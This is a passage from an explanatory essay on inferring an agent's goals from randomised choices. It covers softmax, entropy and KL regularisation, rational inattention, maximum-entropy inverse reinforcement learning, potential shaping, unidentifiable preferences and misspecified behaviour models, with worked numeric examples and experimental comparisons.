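The calculation also assumes the standard penalty, which developers don't always use. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) that some recent methods for training models to reason omit the penalty to allow larger changes. A penalty proposed in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) doesn't tie incorrect responses to the reference policy, so a change in the relative frequency of two wrong answers would reveal little about their rewards.

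Even with the standard penalty, the reward may not be the average score of a single response. Some developers train a model to succeed at least once in k attempts. Matrenok and colleagues prove that the best policy is then the same as for an ordinary reward with a different penalty for each prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and the tuned model is right with probability p, training raises the log-odds of a correct answer by

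β × k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)

With four attempts, this is 0.11β on an easy prompt that the tuned model gets right 70% of the time, and 2.92β on a hard prompt that it gets right 10% of the time. Someone who assumed the ordinary objective would conclude that the reward for a correct answer was 27 times as large on the hard prompt, although the reward was 1 on both prompts.

### When precision is costly

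The same mathematics can describe an agent that doesn't value variety but randomises because being more precise takes effort. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from the agent's prior behaviour, p₀, to its final behaviour, p. They compare this to pushing a gas molecule into one part of a box, which takes more work the smaller the part is. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, is higher for less likely outcomes, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions, which makes the cost of changing behaviour KL/β.

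For example, suppose a diner orders the fish 90% of the time out of habit, but the lamb's utility is higher by 1.35/β. Reducing the fish to 70% gains 0.27/β in expected utility and takes 0.15/β in effort. Always ordering the lamb would gain 1.21/β but take 2.30/β in effort, so the diner is better off keeping most of the habit. β represents the agent's resources. When β is close to zero, the agent acts almost entirely from habit, and when it is very large, the agent almost always takes the best option.

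The two motives lead to different choices if the agent can avoid the effort. If a friend offered to order the better dish every time, a diner who randomised only to save effort would accept, but one who valued variety for its own sake might refuse.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, place the cost in learning about the options. Their agent doesn't know what A and B are worth, and can investigate before choosing. The cost is 1/β for each unit by which the investigation is expected to reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions it must ask. They prove that, when the true utilities are u_A and u_B, the agent chooses A with probability

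P_A × exp(βu_A) / (P_A × exp(βu_A) + P_B × exp(βu_B))

P_A and P_B are the agent's own average choice frequencies across all the states it thinks possible. They resemble a reference policy, except that they aren't imposed from outside and depend on the agent's beliefs and the cost of information. If the options look alike before the agent investigates, the averages are equal and the formula becomes ordinary softmax.

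Suppose A pays 1 in state 1, B pays 1 in state 2, each pays nothing otherwise, and the agent gives state 1 a probability of 0.6. With β = 1.10, the agent investigates until it is 75% sure of the option it chooses. It chooses A 87.5% of the time in state 1 and 44% of the time in state 2, or 70% of the time overall. An observer who ignored the states and applied ordinary softmax to the overall record would conclude that A is better by 0.85/1.10 = 0.77, but A's expected payoff before investigating is only 0.2 higher than B's. If the agent had started at least 75% confident in state 1, it would have chosen A every time without investigating.

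This agent also avoids the red-bus problem. If it knows that two buses are equally good, learning about one is enough, and adding the second doesn't reduce how often it drives. In other cases, a new option can make the agent more likely to choose an existing one, which violates Regularity. Matějka and McKay stress that their results depend on measuring information by entropy. Costly attention alone doesn't imply softmax. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs and a given set of prior beliefs, the choice probabilities can match any model that adds random terms to fixed utilities.

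### Can a rational agent value its own randomness?

An entropy bonus seems to contradict expected utility theory, which says that a mixture can't be worth more than its best part. Pitis argues that this rule should apply when the environment randomizes, but not when the agent chooses. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 8. If the environment gives the agent A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the lottery is worth the weighted average, 9.4. If the agent chooses with those same probabilities, the situation can be worth more because the agent is also able to do otherwise.

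The theorem assumes that there are at least three actions and that the agent meets these conditions:

- It maximises expected utility when comparing lotteries over deterministic plans, and its preferences between plans stay consistent over time.
- The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. Pitis calls this Value IIA.
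- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the set of options worse.

Pitis proves that such an agent must use softmax, value each set of options at its expected reward plus H/β, and follow the soft Bellman equation. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c. A function of the gap that turns sums into products in this way, and increases with the gap, must have the form exp(βd), which gives softmax.
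2. Let f(p) be the loss from removing an action that the agent takes with probability p. We can build a set of options by adding actions one at a time, and its value must be the same whatever order we use. Together with step 1, this is possible only if f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β. Adding up these amounts gives the expected reward plus H/β.
3. Using this value for every future state gives the soft Bellman equation.

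In the example, removing B lowers the agent's total by −ln(0.7)/β = 0.84, from 10.84 to 10. Removing A lowers it by 2.84, to 8. Pitis therefore interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the value of being able to choose an action instead of having the environment impose it.

The freedom to deviate is clearly valuable if the agent may learn something before it acts, but ordinary expected utility already accounts for that. If the agent won't learn anything, it is hard to see what this freedom is worth. Pitis accepts that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable, and describes Value IIA as a strong assumption that much of the result depends on. The bonus also counts duplicates as real options, so an agent that already had one button worth 10 would give up as much as ln(2)/β = 1.64 units of value for a second button that did the same thing.

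The theorem describes how an agent should act if its designer accepts the conditions, so it isn't evidence that any existing agent values choice. It doesn't determine β, and it doesn't apply to the running example if A and B are the only actions. The usual reasons for making an agent random, such as exploration and robustness, don't require softmax in particular.

### Recovering the reward from a sequence of choices

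Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the agent maximises reward plus entropy. The observer looks for a reward function whose soft Bellman equation makes the recorded actions most probable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that this is the same statistical model as one in which the agent's utilities include Gumbel noise. Economists and computer scientists have therefore been solving the same problem under different names.

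Suppose the observer has unlimited data and knows β, the discount factor and how actions change the state. The policy still doesn't determine the reward, because of the ambiguity that van der Laan and colleagues worked around. It is called potential shaping, and the number Φ(s) for each state is called a potential:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (average Φ of the next state)

Shaping raises every Q(s, a) in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the policy doesn't change. Kang explains that, conversely, two reward functions that produce the same policy in the same environment differ only by potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general sets of states and actions, except that the reward functions may also differ in situations the agent never encounters.

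For example, suppose an agent lives in one of two towns, East and West. Each day it can stay (A) or move to the other town (B). Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose that staying pays 0.85 in either town and moving pays nothing. The towns are equally good, so the agent stays 70% of the time. Now set the potential to 10 in East and 0 in West:

| Town and action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
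| East, stay | 0.85 | 0.85 + 10 − 9 = 1.85 |
| East, move | 0 | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 |
| West, stay | 0.85 | 0.85 + 0 − 0 = 0.85 |
| West, move | 0 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 |

Under the shaped reward, leaving East earns the agent 8.15 more than staying. But the agent is then in West, where it can't collect the extra rewards available in East and loses 9 if it returns. These effects cancel exactly, and the agent again stays 70% of the time in both towns.

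An observer who chose the wrong one of these two reward functions would predict the agent's behaviour perfectly in the original environment, but could be wrong if the environment changed. Suppose the road out of East closes, so that an agent that tries to leave ends up back in East, but its reward for each action stays the same. With the original reward, it still tries to leave 30% of the time. With the shaped reward, it collects 10 for every attempt and tries to leave more than 99.9% of the time.

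Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching the agent pursue the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. The environments are too similar if shaping can still produce a second reward function that fits the behaviour in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this happens when one potential changes the reward in the first environment exactly as another potential changes it in the second.

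Economists usually observe the agent in only one environment and assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Kang gives the proof that these assumed rewards, if correct, are enough to determine all the others. In John Rust's 1987 study of when a manager replaced bus engines, the action was replacing the engine, whose cost was part of the model. In our example, if we knew that the reward for moving was zero in both towns, we could reject the shaped reward immediately.

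Computer scientists have also tried to separate the reward from the potential automatically. Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an imitator's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward and a potential. Kang shows that even with a perfect imitator, the score gives only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities. Recovering the reward from this requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on the state and that each action's outcome is certain. The two-town example breaks the first condition, since staying and moving give different rewards in the same town.

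## Can behaviour alone show which reading is right?

Observing the agent in only one situation can't show which reading is right, because every reading is compatible with a 70/30 split in its choices. Some readings are mathematically equivalent, so they predict the same behaviour however the utilities change. Others predict different behaviour if someone adds an option, changes an opponent's payoffs or offers the agent a coin to flip. Such changes can rule out some readings, but only given assumptions about how the agent makes decisions, and behaviour alone can't establish all of those assumptions.

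### Errors and costs of precision

Softmax describes both an agent that makes Gumbel errors and an agent that gets a bonus for entropy. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) showed that a similar equivalence holds for any additive random utility model, in which the agent adds a random term to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. An agent with no random terms would have the same choice probabilities if it deliberately chose them to maximise expected utility minus a particular penalty that depends on them.

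The proof is short for two options, A and B. Let d be the utility gap between them, and let F(d) be the probability that the errors don't outweigh that gap.

1. The error-prone agent takes A with probability p = F(d).
2. The deliberate agent pays a cost c(p). If it raises p slightly, its expected utility grows at the rate d and its cost at the rate c′(p). At its best p, these are equal.
3. Choose the cost so that c′(p) is the gap at which the error-prone agent would take A with probability p. The two agents then choose the same p for every d.

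For Thurstone's normal errors, the penalty is −s × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose A is better by 0.52s, the gap that produces a 70/30 split. Compared with tossing a fair coin, the 70/30 mix raises expected utility by 0.10s and the penalty by 0.05s. Always taking A would raise expected utility by 0.26s and the penalty by 0.40s, so the deliberate agent prefers to mix.

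For Gumbel errors, the cost is −H/β, the entropy bonus with its sign changed. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study such deliberate agents more generally. As Pitis notes, they prove that if the total cost is a sum of separate costs for each action, only entropy makes the choices satisfy IIA. They also show that their model corresponds to a form of ambiguity aversion, so the same choices can come from errors, costs or caution.

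Raising the stakes can't separate errors from costs, since a model with costs can match one with errors at every utility gap. The reverse is not always true. In Matějka and McKay's model, precision has a cost for an inattentive agent, and adding an option can make the agent more likely to choose an existing one, which never happens with a random utility agent.

### An adversary that alters the rewards

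Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse an agent that maximises its reward minus a penalty of KL/β for departing from a reference policy. They prove that this objective equals the agent's average reward in the worst case against an imagined adversary, which sees the policy and then alters the reward of each action. The most damaging alteration is to subtract

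(1/β) × ln(p / p₀)

from each reward, where p is the agent's probability for the action and p₀ is the reference probability. If the agent takes an action less often than the reference policy does, this number is negative and the adversary adds to the reward.

Suppose β is 1, the reference policy is 50/50, and the rewards are 0.85 for A and 0 for B. Against the 70/30 policy, the adversary subtracts ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 from A's reward and adds 0.51 to B's. Both rewards are then 0.51, so the agent is indifferent between the actions, as a player is in a mixed-strategy equilibrium.

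The adversary adds to B because it has a budget. The average of exp(β × reduction), weighted by the reference policy, can't exceed 1. Here the average is (1.4 + 0.6)/2, which is exactly 1, so the adversary could take more from A only by giving more to B. The worst it can do depends on the agent's policy:

| Policy | Change to A | Change to B | Average reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.69 | Unlimited increase | 0.15 |
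| 70/30 | −0.34 | +0.51 | 0.51 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

The 70/30 policy guarantees the highest reward against this adversary. An agent that maximises reward plus entropy therefore also chooses the best hedge against the adversary, whether or not anyone designed it to.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, had proved a similar result for a plain entropy bonus. Without a reference policy, the formula uses ln p, so the adversary adds 0.36 to A and 1.20 to B. It is strange for an adversary to raise both rewards, and Brekelmans and colleagues trace some surprising earlier conclusions about robustness to leaving out the reference policy. The two versions differ by a constant, ln(2) = 0.69, which doesn't affect the agent's policy.

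An observer can't tell from the policy alone which adversary the agent is guarding against. With a 90/10 reference, the same 70/30 record is the best reply to an adversary that adds 0.25 to A's reward and subtracts 1.10 from B's. Changing β, or measuring the departure from the reference in another way, gives a different adversary. The observer can test whether the agent is hedging in this way if the rewards, the reference and β are already known. If A's true reward were 2 higher than B's in the 50/50 example, it would still be 1.15 higher after the adversary's changes, and 70/30 would not be the best hedge.

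The equivalence also covers only changes to rewards. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that no penalty based only on the policy and the normal workings of the environment can stand in for a worst case over changes to how the environment responds to actions. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent moves an object and an obstacle then blocks the best path. An agent with a bonus for spread-out actions mostly made small departures from one route and could fail badly, while one with a bonus for visiting a wide range of states often got round the obstacle. Eysenbach and Levine had seen the bonus for spread-out actions succeed in a similar test, so it doesn't always keep an agent to one route. But an observer who suspects that an agent is hedging against blocked routes should check whether it varies its routes as well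 as its individual steps.

### A reward for every record

Maximum-entropy IRL can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows this by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability, the same substitute for the reward that van der Laan and colleagues use. Applying softmax with β = 1 to these rewards then recovers the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

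This also works for sequences of choices. If future values are zero, the exponentials in the soft Bellman equation are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the value of every state is ln(1) = 0, as assumed. Future values then don't affect any choice, and the agent's policy is optimal.

The same calculation would fit the behaviour of a penalty kicker or a Thompson sampler, both of which can act randomly without valuing entropy. So a perfect fit is not evidence that the agent values randomness, and if the agent chose for some other reason, the reward the method recovers may not be the agent's own. Haile and colleagues made a similar point about quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which can fit behaviour in any single game if the errors are unrestricted.

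### Goals and decision procedures

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that watching an agent in every situation and choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to show which reading is right. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, errors and biases. They assume the observer already knows what the agent does in every situation and only has to find a reward function and a planner that together produce that behaviour.

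Any reward will do, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. The theorems concern deterministic policies, including pseudo-random ones, but the same construction works for a planner that outputs probabilities. All of these pairs give a 70/30 record:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| A is better by 0.85 | Softmax with β = 1 |
| B is better by 0.85 | Softmax with β = −1, which favours worse actions |
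| Nothing matters | Mixes 70/30 whatever the reward |
| 1 for following the 70/30 policy, 0 for any other | Picks the policy with the highest reward |

Potential shaping is a milder problem, since an observer can often resolve it by watching the agent in several environments. New environments don't help the observer tell which reading of the randomness is right, because the observer can define a planner that matches the agent's behaviour in those too.

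The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Suppose one of two options, A and B, is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1, but a helper doesn't know which is which. If the helper always supplies A, the agent may end up 2 worse off than with B, which is the largest possible loss. If the helper tosses a fair coin, the expected loss is 1 whichever option is better, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

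Scientists often deal with ties like this by preferring the simpler hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has two steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. A program can run its planner on its reward to get the policy, and then build a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward. That takes only a few extra instructions, so "nothing matters" is almost as simple as the simplest explanation. The same is true of a reward for following the policy. Reversing both the reward and the planner is also easy, so any goal is about as simple as its opposite.
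2. A pair that people would find reasonable has to describe the agent's biases in detail. For example, it has to say why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and sometimes change their minds. A reasonable pair therefore contains information that isn't in the policy, and is probably more complex than the degenerate ones.

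Step 1 is proved, provided the programming language can express these operations briefly. Step 2 is only a conjecture, and there is a good objection to it. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might calculate what the person wants and how they would try to get it. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it. Showing that the reasonable pair is complicated doesn't rule this out, since human behaviour is complicated too.

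But even if the objection is right, simplicity favours the reasonable pair only slightly. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a rival that is 3 bits longer is still an eighth as probable, and there may be many rivals. The reversed pair in particular has a prior probability close to that of the reasonable pair.

Physicists could describe the universe with no laws and a complete list of events, yet preferring simpler descriptions seems to lead them to real laws. One might therefore object that the argument would rule out physics. The comparison is useful, but a physicist mainly wants to predict, and can test a proposed law with a new experiment. The observer here can already predict everything the agent will do, and still has to decide which part of that behaviour to count as the goal.

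Asking the agent helps only if we also assume that the agent is sincere and knows why it acted. Under that assumption, a diner who says they ordered the lamb by mistake has given evidence about their planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about what an agent is likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. They hope that a few such assumptions and enough data would settle the rest.

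Each of the five readings already makes assumptions of this kind, since none allows a planner that ignores the agent's goals or works against them. If the observer excludes those planners, observing more behaviour can narrow the choice considerably.

### Tests that change the circumstances

The table shows what a simple version of each reading predicts for an agent that starts at 70/30. The noise and entropy columns assume softmax with a fixed β, and the exploration column assumes Thompson sampling. In the opponent column, the agent plays the equilibrium of the guessing game with stakes of 3 and 7. The hedging agent follows maxmin, with payoffs of 3 for A in one state and 7 for B in the other.

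| Change | Noise | Opponent | Exploration | Hedging | Entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add option C | A to B stays 7 to 3 | None, unless C beats the mix | A to B may change | None, unless C improves the worst case | A to B stays 7 to 3 |
| Double every payoff | A rises to 84.5% | None | None | None | A rises to 84.5% |
| Raise the opponent's prize for catching A from 3 to 7 | None | A falls to 50% | None | None | None |
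| Announce the last choice | None | None | None, but an agent that plans ahead takes A | None | None |
| Offer A for certain or a 70/30 coin | Takes A | Takes either, but not a coin the opponent can see | Takes A on the last choice | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| Examine the order of choices | Independent | Independent | A becomes more common | Independent | Independent |

Pitis gives an example in which Thompson sampling violates IIA when an option is added. The agent thinks that a is worth 2 or 5 and that b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. It draws one combination and takes the better option. Then someone adds c, which the agent knows is worth 3.

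| Value drawn for a | Value drawn for b | Choice without c | Choice with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | a | c |
| 2 | 4 | b | b |
| 5 | 0 | a | a |
| 5 | 4 | a | a |

Without c, the agent takes a three times as often as b. With c, it takes a only twice as often as b, because it takes c only when both draws are low, and it would otherwise have taken a in that case. The ratio can change even more for an ε-greedy agent. If it takes A 70% of the time and B 30% because A is its favourite, and then gets a better option C, it will take A and B only when exploring. If it divides its exploration evenly between them, their ratio falls from 7:3 to 1:1.

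A changed ratio doesn't prove that the agent is exploring, since adding the red bus also changes the ratio for commuters whose errors are correlated. Pitis points out that bonuses based on other measures of entropy violate IIA too. The test therefore checks for softmax, which the noise and entropy readings share. Adding a guaranteed payment as option C is more useful for detecting a hedge. The maxmin agent ignores C if it pays less than 2.1 and always takes it if it pays more, whereas a softmax agent takes it a little more often with each increase. An equilibrium player with an opponent can also switch abruptly, so the switch doesn't show whether the agent is hedging or trying to be unpredictable.

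**Raising the stakes.** With 200 choices at each payoff level, a rise from 70% to 84.5% would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is easy to detect. The prediction assumes that doubling a payoff doubles its utility and that β stays the same. If the agent attends more closely when more is at stake, A's share should rise further. If its errors grow in proportion to the payoffs, A's share will not change, and the noise reading will look wrong even though it is right. A program that has finished training may not respond either, unless it takes the new payoffs as input. A rise therefore supports softmax more strongly than the lack of a rise counts against it.

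**Changing the opponent's prize** works as a test only if the agent knows about the change or plays long enough to notice that the opponent has adapted. A response to this test is evidence of a real opponent, because the imagined adversary of Brekelmans and colleagues has no prize that an experimenter could change. The test doesn't separate perfect equilibrium play from QRE, because a noisy player also responds when the opponent's guesses change. Changing the agent's own payoffs can separate them.

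**Removing the value of information.** An agent that explores to improve its later choices should stop exploring on its last one. A Thompson sampler doesn't stop, because its rule ignores how many choices remain. Randomness that persists on the last choice is therefore evidence only against planned exploration. People in the Horizon Task varied their choices more when they had more choices ahead, which Thompson sampling alone doesn't predict. Showing the payoffs of both options after every choice also removes the reason to explore, but it may teach a hedging agent the odds it was unsure of, so randomness that fades would fit both exploration and hedging.

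**Offering a coin.** A coin tossed in public is a good way to tell an agent with an opponent from a hedging agent. An agent with an opponent needs a private coin, because an opponent who sees the coin land before guessing will guess right every time. A hedging agent can use a public coin if it believes the state of the world is already settled, because the state doesn't react to the toss.

The coin is also the only test in the table that distinguishes noise from an entropy bonus. An agent that takes B by mistake should accept an offer to always receive A, while one that values variety should refuse if the offer adds nothing else. The agent may answer by mistake, so the observer should repeat the offer. An agent that values being able to choose, as in the interpretation Pitis defends, may refuse the coin as well. For people, experiments by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that liking a coin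 doesn't show that someone's ordinary variation is deliberate.

**Looking for patterns.** An agent whose errors or tastes persist will produce runs of the same choice even if it learns nothing. Suppose its taste stays the same with probability 0.8 from one choice to the next, and otherwise it draws a new taste that favours A 70% of the time. It takes A 94% of the time after an A and 14% of the time after a B. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) explains that such behaviour can appear to depend on history because earlier choices carry information about the agent's current utility. The paper also proves that random utility places testable restrictions on choices across periods, however tastes change over time. An observer can therefore use the order of choices to test for random utility, but counting runs isn't enough.

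### Looking inside the agent

If the agent is a computer program, we can learn some things from its code that we can't learn from its choices. A language model, for example, calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a separate sampling step draws one. Whoever runs the model can usually set a sampling temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model is choosing between two words, a 70/30 split in its choices could come from a model that learned 70/30 and runs at T = 1, or from one that learned 84.5/15.5 and runs at T = 2. Someone with access to the sampling step can check T and avoid treating the operator's setting as part of what the model learned.

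The training objective can show whether the developers included an entropy bonus, how large it was and what reference policy they used. That can be enough to distinguish an entropy bonus from errors that happen to follow softmax. It doesn't distinguish a taste for variety from a hedge against altered rewards, because the equivalence that Brekelmans and colleagues prove applies to the objective itself, so the developers could have written the same formula for either reason. A trained program also may not have the objective it was trained on.

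Even complete source code leaves some of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Suppose a program stores 0 for A and 0.85 for B, reverses the signs and applies softmax with β = 1, so it takes A 70% of the time. We could call the stored numbers costs, which the program tends to keep low, or rewards, which it tends to avoid. Nearly everyone would call them costs, because people expect a program to work towards its goals, but that expectation isn't in the code.

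For people and animals, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence about the mechanism, such as response times, pupil size and brain activity. These measures can help show when variability enters a decision, but they are less useful for showing what purpose the variability serves.

### When several readings are true

Two readings can both describe the same agent correctly if they are equivalent. An agent that maximises reward minus KL/β is regularised and is also playing its best strategy against the imagined adversary. Asking which description is true makes sense only if the two imply different behaviour in some further situation. For example, an agent that mixes because it is unsure of its rewards should always take A once it learns that they are exactly what they seem, whereas an agent that values variety should keep mixing 70/30.

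Different readings can also be right about different aspects of one agent's behaviour. If Harsanyi's account of mixed strategies holds for a tennis player, the random utility reading is right about each serve, whose direction depends on a passing mood, and the game-theoretic reading is right about how often the player serves in each direction over a match.

Finally, an agent may have several separate sources of randomness. Suppose it picks at random on 20% of choices and uses Thompson sampling on the rest. If its overall share of A is 70%, then

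0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (its confidence that A is better) = 0.7

so it is 75% confident that A is better, not 70%. An observer who saw only the 70/30 record couldn't separate the two sources. But if the observer showed the agent enough payoffs to remove all doubt that A is better, its share of A would rise to 90% and stop there. The remaining 10% of B choices would reveal the rate of random picks, and the observer could then work back to the agent's original confidence.

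## How far off are the inferred beliefs and goals when the reading is wrong?

Measuring the error in an inference requires knowing the right answer. In laboratory games the experimenter sets the payoffs, so a researcher can hide a payoff, infer it from how people played, and check the result. Noti (2021) did this with six models of play in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*.

The data come from an experiment by Selten and Chmura with 12 games, each with two roles and two actions per role. In each of 108 sessions, eight people, four in each role, played a single game for 200 rounds. Noti averaged the choices in each session, hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn, and inferred the hidden payoff by assuming a given model was right.

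Suppose Row plays A with probability p, Column plays Left with probability q, and the hidden number x is Row's payoff when they play A and Left. Under quantal response equilibrium (QRE), solving the softmax equation for x gives

x = (expected payoff of B − (1 − q) × payoff of A against Right) / q + ln(p / (1 − p)) / (βq)

The first term is the Nash estimate, which doesn't contain p because Row is indifferent in a mixed Nash equilibrium. The second term is QRE's correction for how often Row plays A.

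In the game used earlier to illustrate QRE, the prize x was 4, and players with β = 0.75 chose A 70% of the time and Left 43% of the time. The first term gives 1.3 and the correction adds 2.7, for a total of 4. An observer who assumed Nash play would leave out the correction and infer a prize of 1.3, which is two thirds too low. One who correctly assumed QRE but set β to 2.5 would infer 2.1, about half the true value.

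Noti's results with real players were less extreme. The payoffs ranged from 0 to 22, and an estimate counted as a hit if it was within 3 of the true value. The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses.

| Model | Why choices vary | Root mean squared error | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | Players favour actions that leave them less regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | Players best respond to 12 remembered actions of the opponent | 2.39 | 85% |
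| Payoff sampling | Players compare six remembered payoffs from each action | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | Missed payoffs pull players towards the other action | 2.81 | 82% |
| QRE | Players make errors that depend on expected payoffs | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash | Players are indifferent | 3.41 | 69% |

Regret here is the extra amount a player would have earned by using the best single action throughout. The quantal regret method calculates regret for every candidate value of the hidden payoff, then averages the candidates, giving more weight to those with less regret. This average is rarely near either end of the range, which may be why the method produces few large errors but also fewer accurate estimates than most other methods. Its root mean squared error is lower than QRE's, but the difference could be due to chance.

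The comparison doesn't show why people varied their choices. Action sampling attributes the variation to changing beliefs about the opponent and QRE attributes it to errors, but their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The task was also easier than most real inferences. Noti knew the other seven payoffs and restricted every estimate to the range from 0 to 22. The QRE estimates used β = 1.05, the value that best fitted these same games, and an observer who didn't know the payoffs couldn't have found β this way. Success was measured against the experimenter's payoff, so if players were risk averse, a method that correctly recovered their utilities would be scored as wrong.

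### Which mistakes leave the goal intact?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what reward an observer with unlimited data would infer using a wrong model of behaviour. They judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker standard requires it to make the same policies optimal as the true reward, and the stronger one also requires it to rank all the other policies correctly.

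An observer who assumes softmax will always meet the weaker standard if the agent takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. For example, suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 0, and the agent picks at random 45% of the time and otherwise takes A. It then takes A 70% of the time and B and C 15% each. The observer correctly infers that A is best, but also concludes that B and C are equally good. If A became unavailable, a helper relying on this inference would have no reason to choose B over C, even though B is worth 8 more.

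The observer can be sure of meeting the stronger standard only if the agent follows softmax, although the assumed β can be wrong. An observer who assumes the agent always acts optimally has no margin for error under either standard.

Even the weaker guarantee does not cover several readings of a 70/30 record. In the guessing game, softmax implies that the agent prefers A, although the agent is indifferent. An agent with a 90/10 reference policy takes A 70% of the time even though B has the higher reward. A Thompson sampler may take the option with the highest expected payoff less often than either of two uncertain alternatives.

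Maximum-entropy agents, which value varied choices in the future as well as now, can also mislead an observer who assumes ordinary softmax. In the earlier example of a room with seven boxes and a room with three, if each box in the smaller room were worth 0.5/β more, the agent would still go to the larger room 59% of the time, and the observer would wrongly infer that the larger room has the better boxes.

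None of these guarantees covers a wrong discount factor or a mistake about how actions change the state. Suppose the agent that lives in East or West, and earns 0.85 a day for staying in the same town, has a discount factor of 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.9. The observer then can't distinguish the true reward from one with a potential of 1,000 in East, which adds 1,000 for every day that starts in East and subtracts 900 for every day that ends there. Ending a day in East therefore subtracts 900 now and adds 1,000 the next day. At a discount factor of 0.9, that 1,000 is worth 900 now and the changes cancel. At 0.91 it is worth 910, which leaves an extra 10 for every day that ends in East. A helper who combined this second reward with the correct discount factor would advise an agent in West to move, although moving gains it nothing and loses the 0.85.

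*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that, for a very wide class of models, a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, however small the error. In the two towns, an error a tenth as large does the same damage if the potential is ten times as large. An observer who knew that daily rewards never exceeded 1 could reject both potentials, so prior knowledge about the reward can protect against such errors even when the behavioural model doesn't.

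People may not have a constant discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Joining a gym has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 at the next step, and the benefit one step later is 30. At first the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home. An observer who assumes a constant discount factor might explain this as a mistake, although the person followed their preferences both times. Even an observer who knows how such people discount can't, in general, learn enough about their reward to identify the right optimal policy.

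### Can a small modelling error cause a large mistake?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person's behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but they argue that it usually won't. In their constructed example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if a parameter θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The observer sees the person pick 1, assumes softmax, and infers that θ is near 1.

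But suppose the person has a quirk that appears only when θ is close to 0. In a band next to 1 that is half a trillionth wide, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number than softmax implies. They still land in the band only about three times in 10,000, so softmax describes their behaviour almost perfectly. When they do land in it, the choice is overwhelming evidence that they have the quirk, and therefore that θ is near 0, but the observer's estimate is wrong by almost the whole range.

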